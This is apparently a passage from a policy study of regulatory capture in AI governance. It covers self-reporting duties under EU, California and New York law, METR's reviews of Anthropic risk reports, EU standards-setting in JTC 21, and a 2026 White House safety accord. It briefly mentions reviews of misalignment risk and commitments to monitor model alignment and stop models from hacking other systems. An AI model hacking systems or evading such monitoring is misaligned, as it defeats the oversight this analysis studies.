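This defence depends on the group judging compliance fairly accurately. If the group mistakes compliance for evasion, and evasion for compliance, in a fraction *e* of cases, then evading in Scholz's game still saves the company $1 million now but raises next year's expected bill by only 2(1 − 2*e*) million dollars. With *w* at 0.8, complying stops being worthwhile once the group is wrong more than about 19% of the time. Experts disagree about how to tell whether an AI model is safe, so errors on this scale seem quite possible.

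Other groups will be too weak. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that tripartism will not work where the weaker party has neither a power base nor a source of information, and they want governments to pay for lawyers and technical consultants. This is expensive, and in AI a group would also compete with the developers for the same experts. A government close to the industry could also cut the funding.

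Secrecy poses a harder problem, because contestable guardianship relies on ordinary members seeing what their representatives agreed to. But a detailed report on how a model could help someone make a biological weapon might itself help someone make one. A few representatives with security clearance could read it, but then the other members could not easily tell whether those representatives had been captured. The government could publish a summary with the decision and its reasons, though someone would have to decide what to leave out. The group's presence might also make a developer less frank with the agency, a general worry that Ayres and Braithwaite raise themselves.

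Tripartism could also slow decisions down. Ayres and Braithwaite think it may still save time overall, because a group that helps design a pollution plan is less likely to start a campaign against it after the company has paid for the equipment. They also limit the negotiation to one group, partly to avoid delay. But a few weeks of negotiation, which matter little for a scrubber that will run for twenty years, could matter a lot for an AI model that its developer expects to replace within months.

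*Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the book, argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate the subtle and varied ways in which interest groups exert influence, and that their proposals are therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the public better. This is a fair criticism of the lobbying model, in which a company buys influence over one organisation at a time. A company that shapes what everyone in the field regards as reasonable could influence the agency and all the groups at once. Ayres and Braithwaite recognise this kind of capture, but adding more groups does little to stop it.

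*Overcoming Barriers to Better Regulation*, a 1993 review essay in *Law & Social Inquiry*, credits Ayres and Braithwaite in a note with the point that capture can sometimes be efficient, because the company makes the agency consider costs it may have ignored.

### How much evidence there is

*Tripartism* calls its own case "purely theoretical", and the book adds that it is not a practical proposal ready for implementation. Ayres and Braithwaite had not worked out what tripartism would cost. The Australian state of Victoria, for example, had 14,000 workplace safety representatives and only 200 government inspectors, and they wanted local research on whether the representatives were worth the cost.

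The evidence Ayres and Braithwaite discuss is mixed, and one result counts against tripartism. In a 1991 study of workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states, Scholz found that enforcement prevented injuries more effectively when agencies cooperated with most firms and concentrated on the bad ones, as tit for tat would suggest. But enforcement was less effective where workers were more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that poor enforcement may cause workers to get involved, rather than the other way round. They also note that the study measured involvement by the number of complaints per worker, and tripartism offers far more than the ability to complain. Both replies are reasonable, but they leave the study as weak evidence either for or against tripartism.

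Joseph Rees's 1988 study of a cooperative scheme run by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration comes closer. Committees of managers and workers inspected their own sites and quickly solved most problems, including many that the official rules did not cover. The scheme's designers estimated that enforcing the rules could prevent only 40% to 60% of the injuries that led to lost working time. In serious disputes, however, managers agreed only to changes that the rules required, and they sometimes announced what the rules meant without giving reasons. Rees's study and later Australian research led Ayres and Braithwaite to think that weak and disorganised groups were a bigger problem in practice than zealous ones.

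For a systematic review of whether responsive regulation works, Jeroen van der Heijden narrowed more than 1,000 journal articles citing the book down to 30, according to Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020). The review covers the whole approach, including the enforcement pyramid, so even a favourable result would not show that tripartism prevents capture. A direct test would compare how often similar agencies with and without an empowered group let evasion go unpunished.

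In *Responsive regulation*, a summary on his website, Braithwaite now makes the stronger claim that regulation "will be captured and corrupted by money power" unless a third party is involved. The 1992 model does not support this claim, because some companies in it find lobbying too expensive to be worthwhile even without a third party. The book's goals were more modest. One of its two authors was starting with nursing homes, where residents are so powerless that success would be hard to dismiss. The book suggested that public-interest groups should realistically aim to be credible watchdogs rather than equal partners with industry and government.

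## What the law lets developers report about themselves

Officials who depend on a firm for information are in a particularly weak position when the firm also chooses what to share. AI developers decide what to share at several points between running a safety test and sending the government a report, and the law leaves most of these decisions to them.

### One claim, from test to filing

Suppose a developer wants to report that its new model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack without expert help. It picks a test, say 50 hacking problems. If the developer publishes the problems, anyone can try them on the model once it is on sale, but outsiders need the developer's permission to test the model before release. They also cannot tell which other tests the developer ran and left out of its report.

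In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a risk report, a document in which a developer states what dangers it found and why it considers its safeguards sufficient. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published the next day, points out that the company's best tests of automated research had saturated. A test is saturated when a model solves nearly every task in it, and the score can then no longer show that the model falls short of a dangerous level.

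Next, the developer decides how much effort to put into getting the model to succeed. If the model solves a typical problem on 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. The developer can therefore report a score of 5% or 64% for the same model, depending on whether it allows one attempt or 20. Better tools, more time and weaker safeguards can raise the score further. Outsiders can account for these choices only if the report describes them.

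The developer also needs a threshold for calling a model dangerous. If that threshold is 50%, the model counts as safe with one attempt and dangerous with 20. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes California's law as requiring more transparency about how developers define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. That helps outsiders notice when a company changes its threshold, but the company still chooses where to set it.

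Developers write up the results and decide what to remove before publication. Some redactions keep dangerous details from attackers, but people who see only the public version can't tell which redactions are justified and which merely suit the developer. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, read the full version of an Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, so its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) could report that the company had cut five passages.

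Finally, the developer files all or part of the report with a government. What it has to file depends on where it operates and what it sells.

### The EU lets most high-risk systems certify themselves

The EU AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. In seven of the eight high-risk areas the Act lists, the provider assesses its own system without a notified body (an outside organisation with government approval to certify products), according to the text of Article 43 published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The exception is biometrics, where a provider needs an outside assessment unless it fully applies harmonised standards or the European Commission's own specifications, according to the Commission's *Article 43*.

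Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the three parts of the self-assessment. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It compares its technical documentation with the rules for high-risk systems. It also checks that its design process and its plans for monitoring the product match that documentation.

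The provider then signs a declaration that the system complies. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must keep the declaration for ten years and give national authorities a copy on request. It must also register the system in an EU database, although entries for policing and migration go into a non-public section. A rejected job applicant could therefore learn that the screening software exists and that its maker considers it compliant, but could not see the tests behind that judgment. National authorities can demand the documentation. If a provider gives them incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply, Article 99 allows a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

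Providers also make the first decision about whether a system on the list is high-risk. If a provider decides that a system is not high-risk, the provider must still register it, which at least gives the authorities a list of doubtful cases to check.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 law that amended the AI Act, moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The Council of the European Union (2026) blames the postponement on late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The Commission may later extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

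### The EU can test general-purpose models itself

For general-purpose models, the Act combines self-reporting with much stronger powers to check. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches that level, or after it becomes clear that the model will reach it.

Article 53 requires providers to document how they trained and tested a model, and to give this documentation to the AI Office on request. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including by trying to make them misbehave, to reduce the risks they find, and to report serious incidents. Neither article requires providers to publish the results of safety tests. The main document they must publish is a summary of the content they used for training.

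The AI Office can demand documents and other information under Article 91. It can test the model under Article 92 if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code. A provider that refuses, or that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026.

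The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, fills in the details. Signing is voluntary, but developers who accept its safety chapter must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time they release a model with systemic risk. In it they must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and describe the evaluations, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each one. Because the samples are random, developers cannot pick favourable ones, but they can still choose which tests to run. This partly solves the problem in Hakenes and Schnabel's urn model, where the bank draws as often as it likes and shows the official only a favourable ball.

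Signatories also have to bring in independent external evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or they have searched properly and found nobody qualified. The first exception depends partly on the developer's own judgment of how similar the two models are. The public may see only a summary of the Model Report, and the developer can leave out commercially sensitive material.

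Signing the Code does not prove that a developer complies with the Act. According to the Council of the European Union, codes of practice do not create a presumption of conformity, which developers get by following a harmonised standard. The AI Office can therefore accept a developer's Model Report and later find that the developer broke the Act.

The Act excludes research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market, so it is less clear how far its duties apply to models that a company uses only internally. Those models may be the company's most powerful.

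### California and New York rely on publication

California's SB 53 covers internal use more explicitly. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assessed catastrophic risk from using their own models, by default every three months. These summaries are confidential. The public gets the developer's safety framework and a transparency report for each new model. Large developers must summarize their risk assessments in that report and say how far they involved outside evaluators, though the law doesn't require them to involve any.

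Smaller frontier developers have to disclose very little about safety. Davis Wright Tremaine lists seven items that every frontier developer must publish under New York's RAISE Act, and none of them is a test result. They include the model's release date, the languages it supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company.

New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with its Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the statement covers the company's identity, contact details and, for privately held firms, ownership. These details help the state find the developer but don't describe the model. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, whereas California generally allows 15 days, or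 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains.

Both states let developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets and security. California requires a developer to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. If something later prompted an investigation, an investigator could compare the two versions.

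| Rules | What the government receives | What the public sees | Who can check | Maximum penalty for false information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most high-risk uses (from December 2027) | A registration; documents on request | Most of the registration | National authorities | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover |
| EU, models with systemic risk | A notification and incident reports; documents on request | A summary of training content | AI Office, including by testing the model | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
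| EU Code of Practice | A Model Report | Sometimes a summary | AI Office, and usually external evaluators | None of its own; the Act's fines apply |
| California SB 53 | Summaries of internal risk assessments; incident reports | Framework and transparency report | Attorney General, by investigating | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Disclosure statement, risk summaries and incident reports | Framework and transparency report | Attorney General, by investigating | $1 million, then $3 million |

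The penalties differ more than anything else in the table. For a company with worldwide turnover of $10 billion, a 3% fine would be $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The 2026 amendments cut New York's penalties to a tenth of the original $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster.

### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. Its case relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR judged this evidence inadequate because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one person's missing answer as a "no".

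One answer matters in a survey this small. Even if the other 15 employees had all said no, the survey would have ruled out very little. If 18% of the staff held the opposite view, a random sample of 15 would include none of them about one time in 20.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, though it did not accept Anthropic's argument for it. By the time of its review, METR had other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

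The August report led to a more serious disagreement. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

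METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But it found that the report understated the acceleration, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

The public statement was arguably true, because 1.97 is less than 2, but it was unhelpful because the difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimate. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Readers of the public report learned which side of the threshold Anthropic thought it was on, but not how close it was.

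METR's figures do not show that Anthropic's rate of improvement had more than doubled. Most of METR's team thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but according to Brinsa, a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR's main estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The clearest fault in Anthropic's public report is therefore that it sounded more certain than the private one.

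The public can't check METR's work very well either. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's conclusions harder to check. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he also backs a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the redacted evidence.

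Other outside reviews have depended even more on what the developer supplied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR (2026) ran a few tests when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Reviewers in this position can find a miscount or a bad inference, but they are much less likely to find a worrying test result that the developer didn't disclose to them.

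All these reviews concern Anthropic, because it agreed to give METR access. They do not show that Anthropic's reports are worse than those of developers nobody has checked in this way.

### Omissions across the industry

Broader surveys are less detailed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, scored 13 developers on how much they disclosed about their models and their business. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, but the researchers had changed some of the questions and companies, so the fall does not necessarily mean that developers had become more secretive. The range of scores is more informative, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney each at 14. A company can evidently be open despite commercial pressure, although IBM was not competing to build the most powerful model.

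Safety frameworks had similar gaps. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues graded 12 of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost no frameworks set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified how capable a model would have to be before the company paused development. Without such commitments, it is hard to accuse a company of breaking its framework.

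Both studies measure what companies disclose, not whether it is true. They also predate most of the reporting duties in the table, so they are better evidence of what developers disclose voluntarily than of how well the new laws work.

### The case for self-reporting

Developers can test a model as soon as it exists, and again after every change. An agency that had to repeat each test would need scarce staff and expensive computers, and its results might arrive after the developer had replaced the model. Developers also know better where to look for problems, so few outsiders could have written Anthropic's 186-page document, even with full access.

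In some of those pages, Anthropic disclosed an embarrassing eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. As a result, it retroactively worsened its own rating for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that he had doubted the value of these reports but changed his mind because the company revealed alarming things it did not have to. His new view assumes that the company was not silently leaving out the worst. Even an honest self-report cannot include problems the company has not noticed, and Anthropic did not know about this gap for eleven months.

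California's legislators deliberately chose self-reporting after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as a much narrower, "very light-touch" law that relies on transparency to hold developers accountable. Such a law can work without a large agency if developers have good reason to tell the truth.

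Economic theory gives this hope some support. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that a seller who cannot lie may end up revealing everything. If buyers know that the seller has a test result, they treat silence as a sign that the result is bad, so any seller with a better result publishes it. A law that names the tests every developer must run could have this effect. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly let developers choose their tests, so a developer's silence about a test may mean only that it didn't run the test.

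The theory also requires that lying cost a developer more than it saves. Suppose again that an honest report would delay a release and cost the developer $60 million. A $1 million penalty would not deter a company that cared only about money, even if it were certain to be caught. The European maximum of $300 million for a company with $10 billion in turnover would deter it if the chance of paying exceeded 20%. Private lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation add to these costs, so the American laws probably deter lying more than their penalties alone would. But California exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Vague statements are also harder to prove false than precise ones, so a developer worried about liability may say less.

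Whistleblowers make it more likely that a lie will come out, because they can see which tests a company left out of its report. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. New York dropped whistleblower protections and third-party audits from its final act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state's general labour law still protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal conduct or a substantial danger to public safety.

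## Standards and voluntary frameworks written with the industry

A company that certifies its own recruitment software under the EU AI Act has to judge whether the remaining risks are "acceptable". Article 9 sets this test but does not say how much risk is too much. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and employees of the companies that will follow these standards help write them.

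### From a legal duty to a technical standard

Since 1985, EU product laws have usually set only essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. Article 17 of the AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. The standard that sets out what a quality management system must contain has now gone through every stage of development.

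In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten aspects of AI, and it revised the request in 2025. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. The two organisations gave the work to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which they had set up in 2021.

Within JTC 21, a working group of experts drafts a standard and tries to reach consensus on it. Anyone in a member country can then comment through the national standards body during a public enquiry. Normally the national bodies hold a formal vote after the enquiry. But in October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explained that AI standards could skip this vote if the enquiry went well. Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version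 of the standard. CEN and CENELEC describe this as exceptional and temporary, but companies will use the first version to comply with the law, so even a good objection could come too late to affect how they comply.

Finally, the Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, so authorities assume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Companies can prove compliance another way, but most will probably find the standard easier. The European Parliament and member states can still object after citation, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

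The quality management standard, EN 18286, finished its public enquiry in January 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). That was almost three and a half years after the Commission's first request.

### How companies gain weight in the committee

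The most detailed account of JTC 21 comes from a critic, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. For *Bias baked in* (2025), the group interviewed more than ten people involved in European AI standards, several of them anonymously. The report describes a process that rewards anyone who can afford to take part for years.

Experts on standards committees typically pay for their own travel and hotels. National AI committees may list more than a hundred members, but an official on one said that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. An expert from a non-profit organisation needed nine months to get access to the documents. A large company can easily afford to pay an engineer to be one of the few people writing the standards.

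A large company can also join several of the national bodies that hold the votes in JTC 21, generally wherever it has a branch. One expert recalled an apparent consensus among people from seven countries who made very similar points but all had the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations. They must present the position their national committee agreed on, but a committee's leader has some influence over that position.

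Corporate sponsorship of meetings is weaker evidence of capture. Microsoft hosted a JTC 21 meeting at its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored one in Turin that November. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) points out that national bodies take turns hosting and that the meeting after Dublin was at a university.

Readers normally have to buy CEN-CENELEC's quality management standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), although the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires the European Commission to disclose harmonised standards that form part of EU law. Drafts, minutes and members' names remain confidential. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission argued that the ruling does not cover preparatory documents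 and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The Ombudsman noted in an April letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had taken no position on preparatory documents.

### An international standard that the Commission rejected

Companies can gain most by supplying the first draft of a standard. CEN and CENELEC have agreements with the international standards bodies ISO and IEC that give priority to international standards where these meet European needs. By June 2025 JTC 21 had published 11 documents, and the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that most came from ISO and IEC. A vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired the international committee on AI. Corporate Europe Observatory identified the editor of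 seven of the international standards that JTC 21 was considering, and in six cases the editor was a company representative.

One of these standards, ISO/IEC 42001, already covered management systems for AI, and a Microsoft employee had edited it. According to an anonymous expert on both committees, large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it for Article 17.

ISO/IEC 42001 concerns risks to the organisation, while the AI Act concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose a company finds that its recruitment software wrongly rejects disabled applicants. Fixing it would cost €2 million, and the company expects to lose €500,000 in lawsuits and lost sales if it does nothing. If it considered only its own risks, it should leave the software alone, but the Act requires it to consider the harm to the applicants.

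The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, and JTC 21 went through it line by line, keeping only what fitted the Act, to produce EN 18286. If the expert's account is right, companies tried to get a weaker rule and a public authority stopped them. The companies may not have intended to weaken anything, since a company that sells worldwide has good reason to want a single standard. The dispute still delayed the work on quality management by more than a year.

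### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who described themselves, or were described by others, as members, and added a few from other websites. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Almost a quarter of the company representatives worked for American firms, including four each from Microsoft and IBM.

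The researchers acknowledge that their list is incomplete and that they could not confirm everyone on it. They see no reason to suspect bias, but consultants looking for clients may well advertise their committee work more than civil servants do. The Commission told them that JTC 21 had more than 200 experts. If there were exactly 200, and all 143 people on the list were members, the share from companies and consultancies could be from 39% to 68%, depending on who the other 57 were.

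| Group counted | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| JTC 21, January 2025 | Corporate Europe Observatory's online search | 55% companies and consultancies, 16% academics and think tanks, 9% civil society |
| National AI committees in France, the UK and the Netherlands | Published membership lists | 56%, 50% and 58% corporate |
| JTC 21, March 2025 | The committee's own questionnaire | More than half from civil society, public authorities and academia, or independent |

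The national figures from the same report, cited in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025), may matter more. They come from official lists, and the national committees decide how their countries vote.

In January 2025 the Commission accepted that industry was in the majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. By February 2026 it was citing the committee's questionnaire as evidence that people from outside industry made up more than half. New members may explain some of the change, but so may differences in how consultants are classified. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample were counted as independents, 62% of that sample would count as outside industry. The questionnaire's results are on a members-only platform, so outsiders cannot check how consultants were classified or how many people answered.

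CEN and CENELEC gave no membership figures in their reply, which the Commission attached to its own. They said they had made unusual efforts to inform the public about this work, including a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit groups "even when the latter mobilise everything they can".

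People with ties to the AI industry have also complained about the imbalance. Kilian, who sits on the board of the German AI Association and runs a company that tests AI, co-wrote *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025). The paper found unequal participation and influence in the committees and warned that the standards could keep start-ups out of the market, which is the danger Stigler described.

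All of these counts measure who has the opportunity to influence a standard, not whether a company changed one or whether the change was bad for the public. A committee with an industry majority could still write strict rules, and a committee with few company members could leave the writing to one well-paid editor. To show capture, a researcher would need the successive drafts, the comments companies made on them, and an argument that the wording the companies defeated was better. CEN-CENELEC's confidentiality rules keep the drafts and comments from outsiders.

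### What the Commission can do about a bad standard

The Commission follows JTC 21 more closely than it follows most standards committees. Seven officials attend as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises compliance with the Act. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of detail and how the standards fitted together. The Commission also criticised the cybersecurity draft, and the drafting team began rewriting it, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

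These officials explain the law but do not write the standards, and the Commission says it may not interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements. If a standard fails the final assessment, the Commission can refuse to cite it, but companies then have nothing to follow unless the Commission writes its own rules, known as common specifications, under Article 41. As of February 2026, it had no plans to do so but would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate.

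Common specifications matter even if the Commission never writes any, because JTC 21 has less room to insist on a weak text if the Commission has a credible alternative. In Laffont and Tirole's model, too, being able to do without the other side helps. Yeung and Shaw go further and want the Commission to take charge of politically contested digital standards through common specifications, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*.

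EU funding also helps four organisations representing small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers take part in standards work. Together they receive about €4.2 million a year, which covers all their standards work, not just AI. They cannot vote, but one of them, Small Business Standards, leads the working group that produced EN 18286.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and concluded that standards receive "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them. The Ombudsman also urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. The findings are good evidence that the Commission's checks are real, but whether those checks are enough will depend partly on what officials do when time is short.

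### Late standards and a later law

The Commission originally wanted the standards by 2025. A Luxembourg government factsheet on Portail Qualité lists 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development, but many of the published ones, such as a report on environmentally sustainable AI, give no presumption of conformity. The standard on risk management, probably the most important subject for safety, is still in development. Its draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to public enquiry only in May 2026. The draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went to enquiry the same month, though JTC 21 had expected to send it out in January.

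In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start of the Act's high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support. This would have made the law's timing depend partly on a standards committee, many of whose members work for companies the law regulates. The final amendment set fixed dates instead, but the main date is 16 months later than the original one.

The Commission attributes much of the delay to a shortage of technical experts. Some participants suspect that large companies are slowing the process because they would rather work through ISO and IEC. No direct evidence supports this, and delay also hurts companies that want to know what the law requires. Kilian and colleagues estimate that companies need at least 12 months to adapt to the standards. If so, any standard that the Commission had not cited by 2 December 2026 is too late for the new deadline, and companies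 will have a reasonable case for another postponement.

### Does workable detail have to come from industry?

The Commission's main argument for industry involvement is that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes specialist knowledge. It says that applying the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups would exclude the companies that build AI systems, leaving a committee already short of experts with even fewer.

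The argument for relying on industry's expertise is persuasive for technical questions, such as what a system should record so that investigators can reconstruct a failure. An engineer who has run such a system will know which records are useful and which are too expensive to keep. But engineers have no special authority on questions of fairness, such as how much more often a recruitment tool should be allowed to wrongly reject disabled applicants than other applicants. Because the same committee deals with both kinds of question, industry's technical expertise also gives it influence over decisions about fairness.

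Committees can also standardise a procedure and avoid the harder question of what outcome to require. A standard might list the steps for finding and reducing bias without setting a limit on it. Hallensleben told Corporate Europe Observatory that this focus on process tends to make outcomes harder to enforce. A company could follow every step, benefit from the presumption of conformity and still sell a discriminatory product.

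The Code of Practice for general-purpose models suggests that companies can supply information for rules without drafting them. Its independent authors published a first draft in November 2024 and the final version in 2025, much faster than JTC 21 has worked. They did consult the industry, and Corporate Europe Observatory complained that model developers had separate workshops with the chairs, which other groups could not attend.

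### The White House accord of September 2026

In July 2023, leading technology companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. *Starting with private sector commitments will help the US* (Center for Data Innovation, 2023) welcomed them because companies and officials could agree on such commitments and refine them much faster than legislators could pass a law. The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, also had the advantage of speed.

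The accord's signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord's four commitments, which cover technical controls, internal oversight staff, outside assessment and board review. The commitments originally had no deadlines, but in December the companies and the White House task force agreed on the dates below, which Stan lists.

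| Commitment | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) | Announce a roadmap and timeline | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| Staff with the authority to stop models from hacking other systems | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | – |
| Outside assessment | Hire an external auditor | – |
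| Independent board committee | – | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance |

The dates make it easy to see whether a company has taken each step, but not how well. A company could form a team of two, hire an undemanding auditor, publish a vague roadmap and adopt minimum standards that it already meets, and it would have kept every promise with a deadline. The last promise has no deadline, so the company would not clearly break it even if the board meeting never took place.

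The accord specifies no penalty and no enforcer. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, saying the models are so complex that it is very hard for outsiders to get into them. In capture theory, this information asymmetry is a risk, but Trump offered it as a reason to trust the companies. He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with misuse. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers and might have a case against one that broke a public promise.

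In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, had rejected reliance on self-regulation shortly before the signing. His *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, published by the Brookings Institution, stresses the need to ensure that AI labs' decisions serve the public interest. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord can work only if backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight.

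Londoño is right that the accord is better than no commitments. It should help more people notice a problem, and a company that misses a published deadline will have to explain itself. Wheeler's objection matters most when safety is expensive. A company that breaks the accord to avoid a costly delay loses only some goodwill. Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start," but that does not commit Meta to anything further.

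State law could give the accord more force. If companies copy their new controls into their New York safety frameworks, those controls will become enforceable there. The minimum standards due in January may also come to count as the "industry consensus best practices" that those frameworks have to address. The minimum standards would then serve some of the same purposes as JTC 21's standards in Europe, but would not need a public authority's approval first.

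## Regulatory sandboxes: the EU design and the record in finance

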